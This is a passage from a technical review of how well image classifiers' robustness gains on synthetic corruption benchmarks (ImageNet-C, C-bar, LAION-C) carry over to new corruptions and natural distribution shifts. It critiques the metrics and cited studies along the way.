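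The plain-error result also does not show that AutoAugment generalises best. On ImageNet it improves on the baseline by only 3.1 points, so it had little gain to lose, and a defence with no effect would have shown no deterioration. Retained gain partly corrects for this but becomes unstable when the original gain is small, as AutoAugment's fall from 65% to 1% illustrates. The 80% figure on CIFAR-10 is more dependable because the original gain there was 7.6 points.

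The overlap that Sun and colleagues suspect cannot explain most of AutoAugment's benefit for ordinary classifiers. When Yin and colleagues removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast operations, average accuracy on their version of CIFAR-10-C was still 86%, compared with 77% for ordinary training. Similarity without exact overlap may contribute, as it does for the geometric transformations and motion blur.

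### Recent defences tested on both benchmarks

Some recent work reports results on C and C-bar side by side. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), which combines synthetic images with changes of style, reports both for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. However, it uses only the original fifteen corruption types when comparing its results with earlier papers and the public leaderboard RobustBench.

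A high retained gain on C-bar is meaningful only if C-bar really is unfamiliar to the defence. AFA, for example, has a retained gain of 110% on ResNet-50, but it trains on single waves, which are also one of the ten ImageNet-C-bar types. (FourierMix also gained slightly more on CIFAR-10-C-bar than on CIFAR-10-C when compared with AugMix.)

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that does not add altered pictures to the training set, so the network is less likely to have trained on the corruptions used to test it. The defence changes the filters in the network's first stage, each of which responds to a small pattern such as an edge. During five early rounds of training, it compares the filters' outputs on ordinary pictures with their outputs on copies that have altered contrast and added noise, and stores the best-scoring set of filters. It then keeps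 the more stable half of that set and replaces the other half with flipped, transposed and reshuffled copies of the stable filters. The resulting filters stay fixed while the rest of the network trains.

The table gives the reduction in mean corruption error, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100 on each benchmark. The percentages are therefore not exactly comparable with those calculated from Mintun and colleagues' unscaled errors. The "modern recipe" is a longer training schedule with stronger augmentation.

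| Network | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 28% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 4.7 | −0.6 | −13% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 5.0 | 1.1 | 22% |
| MobileNetV2, modern recipe | 7.6 | 3.7 | 49% |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 2.9 | 3.0 | 103% |
| Average of all 28 ImageNet comparisons | 3.3 | 0.7 | 20% |

The method improved the ImageNet-C score in all 28 comparisons but worsened the ImageNet-C-bar score in ten. The contrast is clearest for the eight ResNet-50 networks that already used another augmentation or regularisation method, such as AugMix or Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures. On average, they gained 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and lost 0.2 on ImageNet-C-bar.

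Yang and colleagues also applied the original fifteen corruption types to ImageNetV2, the re-created test set. The same eight networks gained 3.2 points there, about four fifths of their gain on ImageNet-C. The improvement therefore carries over well to new pictures with familiar corruptions, but not as well to new corruptions. The networks gained 1.5 points on ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions account for scene depth. This fits with ImageNet-3DCC being closer to ImageNet-C than C-bar is.

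Yang and colleagues say that their method does not overfit to specific corruptions, because it improved 40 of 45 combinations of network and ImageNet-C corruption type. But all of those types belong to the original benchmark, and the gains are uneven. For ResNet-50 with the modern recipe, pixelation and the three kinds of noise account for 79% of the total improvement, while scores for fog, snow and brightness get worse. The method selects filters using noise and contrast changes, which are also in ImageNet-C. However, selecting them with RandAugment, a random mixture of common image transformations, worked almost as well on ResNet-18 (34.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C against 34.9%), so direct overlap with the test is unlikely to be the main reason for the gain.

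The results suggest that the filters add a little resistance to new corruptions, even though the retained gain is low. In the eight comparisons, the method lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 1.6 points but left accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar roughly level.

Results on individual networks are uncertain because chance differences between training runs are large compared with these gains. ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6% across eight random seeds, against a baseline of 32.9%. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, the pattern reversed for some newer architectures. EfficientFormer lost 0.7 points on the standard corruptions but gained 2.9 on C-bar, and a small vision transformer gained 0.1 points on the standard corruptions and 2.2 on C-bar. The transformer's accuracy on uncorrupted images also rose by 1.8 points, which could account for much of its gain on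 C-bar.

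## Whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to naturally shifted images

Even the C-bar benchmarks consist of ordinary test pictures edited by a program. A photograph taken in real fog, or of a chair lying on its side, differs from the training pictures in ways that nobody specified, so gains on edited pictures may not carry over to such photographs. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that they rarely did. *The Many Faces of Robustness*, from the same year, reported clear transfer to some natural shifts and none to others. The two papers' measurements largely agree where they overlap, and much of the dispute is about which natural shifts to count.

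### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues use an example with two models to show why a robustness score should correct for ordinary accuracy. Model A has 80% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 75% on shifted ones, while model B has 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted pictures, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

To separate robustness from general accuracy, they first work out what shifted accuracy to expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. They take models trained on ImageNet without any robustness method and fit a line to their accuracies on the two test sets:

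$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=w\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $x$ is ordinary accuracy, $\beta(x)$ is the expected shifted accuracy, and $w$ and $b$ are the fitted slope and intercept. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which makes the relationship straighter. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its shifted accuracy minus the expected value:

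$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on ordinary pictures and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on shifted ones. Relative robustness compares a model with a defence, $f'$, to the same model without it, $f$:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose the line predicts 68% accuracy on the shifted pictures for model A and 80% for model B, but A scores 75% and B scores 76%. A then has an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −4. If B is A with a defence added, the defence has a relative robustness of +1 point, although the improvement in ordinary accuracy predicts a gain of 12 points. A defence that turned B into A would give high effective robustness but lower accuracy on the shifted pictures by one point.

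A useful defence therefore needs both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. Adversarial training often fails this test. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which measures whether a model stays correct across similar neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the average relative robustness among the ResNet-50 versions was −8.5 points.

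### The comparison of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with a robustness method and 30 trained on much more data. For the standard models, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2=1.00$) and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well ($r^2=0.95$), so a defence with a real effect on either would depart visibly from the trend.

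Few gains on synthetic corruptions carried over to naturally shifted images. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. The correlation was −0.01 for ObjectNet. It was higher for two sets of single video frames, at 0.61 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 for YTBB-Robust.

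An average over all corruptions can hide differences between types, so the table gives correlations for six types separately, using the released ImageNet-C files. The last column covers whether models stay correct across neighbouring frames.

| Corruption type | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Neighbouring frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
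| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 |
| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Many defences most improve robustness to noise and JPEG compression, but this was almost unrelated to robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The large values in the last column probably come mainly from the adversarially trained models, which are stable across frames but weak on contrast and other low-frequency corruptions. The correlations also depend on how the test files are made. The correlation between brightness and ObjectNet drops from 0.48 to 0.11 when the corruptions are freshly generated, without the extra compression in the released files.

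Even if robustness to a corruption correlates with robustness to natural shifts, training on that corruption may not help with natural shifts. One model trained on changes in colour saturation lost 1 point of accuracy under such changes, while an ordinary model lost 12. Across neighbouring video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19. Networks trained on fog and on contrast changes had slightly negative effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (−0.8 and −0.4 points, respectively).

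Training on corruptions did help on the single frames from YTBB-Robust. JPEG training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.3 points and Gaussian noise training raised it by 4.0, and both models had positive effective robustness. This may be because frames from online video are often compressed and noisy, but Taori and colleagues leave the cause open. The gains did not appear consistently on the other natural shifts. YTBB-Robust also has only 2,530 images and a less reliable baseline ($r^2=0.83$).

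### Gains that did transfer

*The Many Faces of Robustness* used four new datasets to challenge the view that synthetic robustness is separate from natural robustness. One is ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 artistic renditions. Another contains 1,000 real blurry photographs from Flickr, which allows a direct comparison with the four blurs in ImageNet-C. The table shows percentage errors for ResNet-50.

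| Training | Ordinary photos, ImageNet-R categories | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C blurs | Real blurry photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 62 | 56.9 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 |

DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error on real blur by 7.0 points without improving ordinary accuracy. This is good evidence of transfer, since neither method trains on a blur from the benchmark. But the same network gained about 20 points on synthetic blur, so a little over a third of the gain carried over. With AugMix alone, about two fifths of the gain carried over.

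The improvement on ImageNet-R is larger, at 10.7 points. Taori and colleagues confirmed the gain when they added these models to their own comparison, where DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness on ImageNet-R of 10.2 points with ResNet-50 and 11.2 points with the larger ResNeXt-101. The correlation between corruption robustness and ImageNet-R robustness was 0.76 among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training, but only 0.35 across all non-standard models. The same DeepAugment models had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

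The other two datasets in *The Many Faces of Robustness* vary one condition at a time. StreetView StoreFronts has pictures of shops, with separate tests for a different year, an older camera and a different country. AugMix lowered the error by 0.6 points on ordinary test pictures, by 0.6 on those from the older camera and by 1.3 on shops in France, where the error was still 55.4%. DeepAugment raised the error on all of them. DeepFashion Remixed varies the size, visibility, viewpoint and zoom of clothing. On its 100-point scale, AugMix gained 2.8 points on ordinary pictures and an average of 2.2 on the shifted ones, so it improved classification without adding robustness.

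### Similarity as an explanation

Taori and colleagues report "little to no transfer" from synthetic to natural shifts, while *The Many Faces of Robustness* calls its results "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. Mintun and colleagues proposed that the two papers disagree because gains carry over only when the natural shift resembles the synthetic corruption, as real blur resembles simulated blur, but they did not test this explanation.

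The proposal fits most of the results. Photographs of shops in another country or of objects in unusual positions don't resemble corrupted images, and the defences added little or no robustness on them. Many of the paintings and cartoons in ImageNet-R change texture while leaving the object's shape recognisable, as DeepAugment does, though the match is less obvious because they aren't corrupted photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* concludes that the defences help with changes in texture and local image statistics.

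A proper test would need a measure of similarity. The minimal sample distance does not apply directly because it relies on the average change between an image and its altered version, and naturally shifted images have no matching originals. Researchers would have to compare whole collections of images, and differences in content could obscure any difference in image quality.

ImageNetV2 may also be a weak test here. *The Many Faces of Robustness* cites an analysis in which Engstrom and colleagues estimate that correcting for statistical bias in how the images were selected reduces the usual accuracy drop from 11–14 points to 3.6. If most of the drop comes from the selection, a defence has little real shift to overcome, and its failure to help is less informative. This objection does not apply to ObjectNet, where the defences also failed.

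### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

If similarity matters, a benchmark with more varied corruptions should predict natural robustness better. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested this with 40 corruption types. They first measured how much training on one corruption helps with another. For corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they train one network on each, called $m_1$ and $m_2$, and a third network, marked 0, on clean pictures only. The overlap score is

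$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{0}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{0}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{0}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{0}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

where $R^{m}_{c}$ is network $m$'s accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its accuracy on clean pictures. The first fraction is the gain on $c_2$ from training on $c_1$, as a share of the gain from training on $c_2$ itself, and the second is the reverse. A score near 1 means that the two corruptions are nearly interchangeable as training.

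Laugros and colleagues grouped corruptions with similar overlap scores into six categories. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture. They assembled thousands of random benchmarks and measured how well the accuracy drop on each correlated with the drop on five natural test sets, across 21 models. For benchmarks of six corruption types, the mean correlation was 0.668 when the types came from two categories and 0.716 when they came from all six. Including unequal numbers of types from each category lowered the correlation, and using larger benchmarks raised it.

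The table compares their largest balanced benchmarks, which have 18 corruption types, with ImageNet-C. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

| Natural test set | Balanced benchmarks | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 0.707 | 0.565 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.729 | 0.642 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.725 | 0.641 |
| ObjectNet | 0.796 | 0.807 |
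| ImageNetV2 | 0.785 | 0.857 |
| Mean | 0.748 | 0.702 |

The number of corruption types does not explain the balanced benchmarks' higher mean correlation, because balanced benchmarks with only 12 types averaged 0.740, and ImageNet-C has 15 types. But the advantage is modest and reverses on ImageNetV2, which Laugros and colleagues leave for later work to explain. With 21 models, a correlation near 0.7 also has a standard error of about 0.1.

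These correlations look far stronger than the 0.24 from the 204-model comparison, mainly because Laugros and colleagues use a different measure, the plain drop in accuracy, which tends to be smaller for more accurate models on every test. They state that their models have comparable ordinary accuracy, but the models range from ResNet-18, at about 70%, to a heavily pretrained ResNeXt-101, a smaller version of which reaches 82%. Some of the correlation therefore probably reflects the models' general quality.

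Their result still bears on spectral benchmarks. By the criterion of category coverage, CIFAR-10/100-F is narrow, however evenly it covers the spectrum.

### Correlation across models and transfer of one defence's gain

More recent evidence for synthetic tests comes from semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a picture, for instance as road or pedestrian. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, on two sets of pictures. One set was Cityscapes pictures with the fifteen standard corruptions applied at the middle severity. The other was ACDC, a collection of real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across networks, mean performance on the two sets correlated at 0.759.

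Individual corruptions varied widely in how well they predicted performance in natural conditions. Simulated snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.867), even though the two look different to people. Simulated fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.349), as did brightness changes for performance at night (0.270). Simulated frost, which overlays a translucent picture of ice, predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than simulated fog did. A corruption's name therefore does not reliably indicate which natural condition it represents.

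Agnihotri and colleagues compare raw scores and do not control for performance on ordinary pictures. A newer network that segments everything better will do better on both tests, which produces a correlation even if corruption robustness plays no part. A partial correlation can remove this effect. If $x$ is performance on synthetic corruptions, $y$ performance on real ones and $z$ performance on ordinary pictures, it is

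$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

If ordinary performance had a correlation of 0.87 with each of the other two measures, it would account for almost all of the reported correlation of 0.759, leaving a partial correlation of about 0.01. If those correlations were 0.5, the partial correlation would still be 0.68. The paper does not give the figures needed to choose between these cases.

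The study also compares architectures rather than defences. Its result supports using synthetic corruptions to choose among existing segmentation networks, but it does not show that a defence which adds ten points on synthetic corruptions will add anything in real fog. To find that out, researchers would have to test the same network with and without the defence on both synthetically corrupted and naturally shifted images, as *The Many Faces of Robustness* did with blur.

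Methods can also rank differently on synthetic and natural tests. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares vision transformers trained to imitate a teacher network with others that were fine-tuned or trained from scratch, and the methods rank differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. The paper does not resolve this discrepancy, because its ImageNet-C comparison includes only one fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch. Training time also affected the results, with one imitating network's ImageNet-C score rising from 64.5% partway through training to 70.7% at the end.

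### More realistic test pictures

Another approach is to make the synthetic images more realistic, as Kar, Yeo and colleagues did in 2022 with 3D Common Corruptions, the basis of ImageNet-3DCC. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) lists among these corruptions blur that depends on depth, lighting that varies across the scene, and objects hidden because of the camera's position. Standard corruptions such as defocus blur treat near and distant objects alike.

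Gains on ImageNet-C partly carry over to its 3D version. For AFA, the defence that adds single waves to training pictures, the gain on the 3D version was 71% to 91% of the gain on ImageNet-C, depending on the network. For the eight augmented or regularised ResNet-50 networks to which Yang and colleagues applied their filter-selection method, the proportion was about 38%. The 3D version still uses edited test pictures with the original objects and scenes, so it tests sensitivity to more realistic blur or lighting, not recognition in new surroundings.

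In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) instead generated new pictures with a diffusion model, which creates images from text descriptions. They trained a small set of extra weights for each combination of object category and shift. Gradually scaling up these weights adds more snow to a scene, for example, while mostly preserving its layout. The benchmark has 192,168 pictures in 100 ImageNet categories, with six kinds of weather and eight artistic styles at five severities. An automatic filter removes pictures that no longer show the right object, and a user study found this fault in about 1% of the remaining pictures.

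The rankings of more than 40 classifiers sometimes changed with the severity of the shift. For example, under a shift towards painting, one vision transformer did better than the other architectures at a mild setting and worse at a strong one. A benchmark with a single severity would not have shown this. Dünkel and colleagues also found that larger models lost less accuracy, but this advantage disappeared once they controlled for ordinary accuracy. Within one family of transformers it reversed, with a partial correlation of −0.36 between size and shifted accuracy. The segmentation study lacks this control.

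The pictures are realistic, but they are generated. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV, a set of real photographs sorted by condition, stayed about 95% accurate on the generated weather up to a moderate setting. Even at stronger settings, it was more accurate than on the real photographs. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other ways the real photographs differ, such as image size and quality. The generated weather may also obscure objects less.

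None of the classifiers had a corruption defence such as AugMix or DeepAugment, so the benchmark has not yet shown whether those defences' gains extend to generated snow or fog. In a side experiment, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on an equal mixture of ImageNet and CNS-Bench images raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. Dünkel and colleagues had modelled the eight styles largely on ImageNet-R, so the synthetic training helped with a natural shift it closely resembles, as Mintun and colleagues' proposal predicts.

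### The frequency content of natural shifts

A spectral defence would be most likely to help with natural shifts that disturb the frequencies it protects. In *Models Out of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) tried to place a natural shift on the same frequency scale as the corruptions. They found that CIFAR-10.1, a later re-creation of the CIFAR-10 test set, differs from the original mainly at low frequencies, as images with altered brightness or contrast do.

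The comparison between synthetic corruptions and CIFAR-10.1 is indirect because their spectra were computed differently. For a corruption, each original picture was subtracted from its corrupted version, and the power spectrum was calculated from the difference. CIFAR-10.1 contains different photographs from CIFAR-10, so the only option was to subtract the average spectrum of each category in one set from that in the other. Photographs hold most of their energy at low frequencies, so almost any two collections would differ most there. The result describes the average spectra of the two sets but does little to explain why networks misclassify particular pictures in CIFAR-10.1.

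On corrupted images, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when the spectra of the training and test images matched more closely. AugMix did better than Gaussian noise augmentation on contrast and defocus blur, but worse on Gaussian and impulse noise. These results support using frequency as a rough guide, although the fog-noise experiment shows that a matching spectrum is not enough.

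They also tested sensitivity to amplitude. They took two pictures, kept the phases of the first, and gradually replaced its amplitudes $a_0$ with those of the second, $a_1$:

$$a_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,a_0+\lambda\,a_1,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

They recorded the network's prediction at each of 100 steps. A network insensitive to amplitude keeps its original prediction for more steps, and its predictions vary more smoothly.

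Across 33 versions of CLIP, these measures predicted accuracy on shifted images, including ImageNetV2 and synthetic corruptions, often with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that lower sensitivity to amplitude helps explain CLIP's robustness. But all 33 versions are blends of the original and fine-tuned weights of three networks, so they are far from independent, and any two properties that change steadily along the blend would correlate strongly. CLIP's web-scale training data could also have produced both the lower sensitivity and the robustness.

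The relationship was weaker in the CIFAR-10 networks, where the amplitude and phase measures did not explain most of the differences in robustness to high-frequency corruptions. Across all the experiments, no single measure was consistently a good predictor. This limits what the result implies for FourierMix. Reduced sensitivity to amplitude could help with natural shifts, but no network in these experiments was trained to reduce that sensitivity and then tested on natural images to measure the effect.

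### Which natural shifts a spectral defence could help with

A defence against disturbances at chosen frequencies could plausibly help when a natural shift changes image quality but leaves the object and its surroundings much the same. The evidence differs greatly by type of shift, and most of it comes from general augmentations such as AugMix, not from spectral defences.

| Natural shift | Could a spectral gain help? | What researchers have measured |
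|---|---|---|
| Blur | Yes, if the defence reduces reliance on fine detail | DeepAugment + AugMix lowered error on real blurry photos from 58.7% to 51.7%, about a third of its gain on synthetic blur |
| Sensor noise | Yes, this is the closest match to added random patterns | No direct test of real sensor noise; noise training added 4.0 points on YouTube frames, and AugMix gained no more on an older camera than on ordinary pictures |
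| Fog and other weather | Partly, since fog also fades and hides objects | Frequency-specialised networks had 14.5% error on real bad-weather road scenes, against 16.2% for a strong augmented pair |
| New artistic styles | Possibly, if training reduces reliance on texture | DeepAugment + AugMix lowered ImageNet-R error by 10.7 points; the frequency-specialised networks gained 0.7 |
| New viewpoints and backgrounds | Unlikely | DeepAugment had no effective robustness on ObjectNet; the frequency-specialised networks gained 1.5 points in accuracy there |
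| New places | Unlikely | AugMix lowered error on French shopfronts from 56.7% to 55.4% |

The frequency-specialised networks of Saikia and colleagues are the only defence in the table designed around spatial frequency. Their clearest gain on naturally shifted images was in bad weather, but most of their gain on synthetic corruptions came from extra augmentation, so the specialisation may have contributed little to the weather result. The average over all the road scenes also does not show the effect in fog separately.

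Most surprisingly, no test isolates real sensor noise, which should be the easiest natural shift for a spectral defence to handle. The closest tests use video frames and images from an older street camera, which also differ from the training images in other ways. The older camera raised the ordinary network's error by only 1.4 points, leaving little for any defence to recover. Photographing the same objects at several sensor sensitivities, with the lighting adjusted to keep the exposure constant, would test this much more cleanly.

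The viewpoint results are slightly more favourable on clothing than on ObjectNet. AugMix gained 3.4 and 6.8 points on the two viewpoint tests in DeepFashion Remixed, compared with 2.8 on ordinary pictures. The larger gain was on clothes that nobody was wearing, where simple speckle noise training also gained 5.2 points. Neither method obviously teaches a network about viewpoint, and *The Many Faces of Robustness* does not explain the gain.

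## Models trained on web-scale data and corruptions they may already have seen

Developers who train a network on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs can choose whether to add noise or blur, but a model such as CLIP, which learns from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, trains on corrupted pictures whether its developers want it to or not. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million picture–caption pairs, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures that resemble the benchmark's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions.

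A model's training data can therefore include a corruption that played no part in the model's design or tuning. Exposure during training could then also explain a high score, even if nobody fitted anything to the test. Robustness gained this way is still useful, since a model trained on blurred holiday photos should also cope with blur in use. But its ImageNet-C score is then weaker evidence of how it would handle disturbances that are rare on the web.

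### Overlap between training sets and test sets

The most careful measurements of exposure concern drawings and paintings, not corruptions. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) compared pictures by the similarity of their CLIP features. It found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified about 35% of the drawings correctly when LAION contained nothing very similar, and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate.

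To find out how much these lookalikes contribute, they retrained CLIP without them. For each test picture $t_i$, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and removed every web picture $x$ that was more similar still:

$$\text{remove } x \text{ if } s(t_i,x)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t_i,z)$$

Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed 8.3 million close matches to the test pictures from a training set of 201 million, and CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ordinary accuracy would reach roughly 14%. They concluded that close matches are not the main reason for CLIP's performance.

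*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up led by the same researcher, overturned much of that conclusion. Removing pictures similar to a sketch of a dog leaves many other sketches in the training set. At least 6.4% of the pictures in the most thoroughly pruned set were still renditions such as drawings, paintings and clip art. The team therefore trained a classifier on 13,000 hand-labelled pictures to separate renditions from natural images, and used it to extract 57 million natural images from LAION. They then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of that size. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had also removed misplaced pictures.

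| Training set of 57 million pictures | Natural test pictures | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on them fell by more than half. The mixed set contains fewer natural images than the natural-only set but still recovers the lost accuracy, which rules out a general loss of variety as the cause. The ratio between the natural-only and random sets stayed nearly constant from 4 million to 57 million images. But on natural shifts such as ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, the natural-only model had the same effective robustness as other LAION models, so exposure to renditions does not explain the advantage on those shifts.

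This result makes a similar effect plausible for corruptions but doesn't show how large it would be. The natural set could still contain noisy or compressed photographs, because the labelling rules counted a photograph as natural if it kept its fine texture. An equivalent experiment for corruptions would remove blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures and retrain the model. That would be harder than removing drawings, because image quality varies continuously and most photographs on the web are compressed to some extent.

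### Comparing models with different training sets

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted pictures beyond what its accuracy on ordinary pictures predicts, so it depends on which pictures count as ordinary. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) show that this choice can change which models appear more robust. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned pictures, and tested both groups on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models generally appeared more robust when the reference was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly did when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures.

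Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both references at once. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on test pictures from the two training sources, the expected shifted accuracy $\beta$ is

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y)=w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b$$

where the weights $w_x$, $w_y$ and the constant $b$ come from a fit to many models. For models trained on 15 million LAION pairs, average effective robustness over four natural shifts fell from 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only reference to 0.00 with both. On ImageNet-R, the share of variation that the prediction explained rose from 22% to 98%.

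Adding a predictor almost always improves the fit, and the LAION models were among those used to fit the formula, so results on models outside the fit are more convincing. The average for downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

These models are better at recognising drawings. The new calculation shows that their accuracy on web pictures, which include many drawings, predicts most of this advantage. This agrees with the retraining results from 2024.

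The method requires knowing what data each model was trained on, which is impossible for many commercial models. It also assumes a steady relationship between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data. Shi and colleagues note that this relationship can fail for corruptions, so their formula may not work on ImageNet-C or a spectral benchmark.

### How LAION-C works

Another way to deal with exposure is to test models on disturbances that are unlikely to appear on the web. Li and colleagues built LAION-C from six artificial distortions:

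- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers scatters patches of other photographs over it.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

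Each distortion has five intensities. The pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, but the task has only 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair, so that people can take the same test. With 273 pictures per category, the benchmark contains 131,040 images.

The team tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category. They practiced on different distortions so that they could not learn the test ones beforehand.

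### Are the distortions new to the models?

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C is further from web training data than ImageNet-C is. They could easily find web pictures like those in ImageNet-C, models find LAION-C much harder, and its features lie further from LAION's. They measured the last of these with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of two sets of features:

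$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

The web search is good evidence that the corruptions in ImageNet-C are familiar to models trained on web-scale data, but not that those in LAION-C are new to them. Photographic mosaics and glitch effects are established styles of digital art, and the code for Glitched builds on a publicly available tool. A fairer comparison would search LAION equally hard for both benchmarks' corruptions.

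The argument from difficulty is the weakest of the three. At the highest intensity, Stickers and Geometric Shapes hide more than 90% of the object, which would make recognition hard even for a model that had often trained on them. The argument is also partly circular, because Li and colleagues chose distortions that challenged models in early tests. They then set the top intensities so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing. Luminance Checkerboard looks as artificial as the others, yet one CLIP-trained transformer classified 98.6% of its pictures correctly, so a distortion can be novel without being difficult.

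The FID avoids this circularity, but some of the distance may come from what the pictures show, since LAION covers far more than ImageNet's categories. Measuring the same test pictures before distortion would separate the effect of content from that of distortion. Like the MMD, the FID also compares whole collections, so it can miss rare examples that a network learns from. A large FID shows that LAION-C is unlike typical web pictures, but a few thousand similar pictures among 400 million would hardly affect it. The nearest-match search used for ImageNet-Sketch would be a better way to check for such pictures.

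Comparing models of similar size gives some further support to the idea that LAION-C's corruptions are new to web-trained models. A base-size transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with many more categories, scored 47.1% on LAION-C. Two base-size networks pretrained on two billion LAION image-text pairs scored 36.4% and 42.3%. Training on web data evidently doesn't guarantee a higher score on this benchmark, although the three networks also differ in design.

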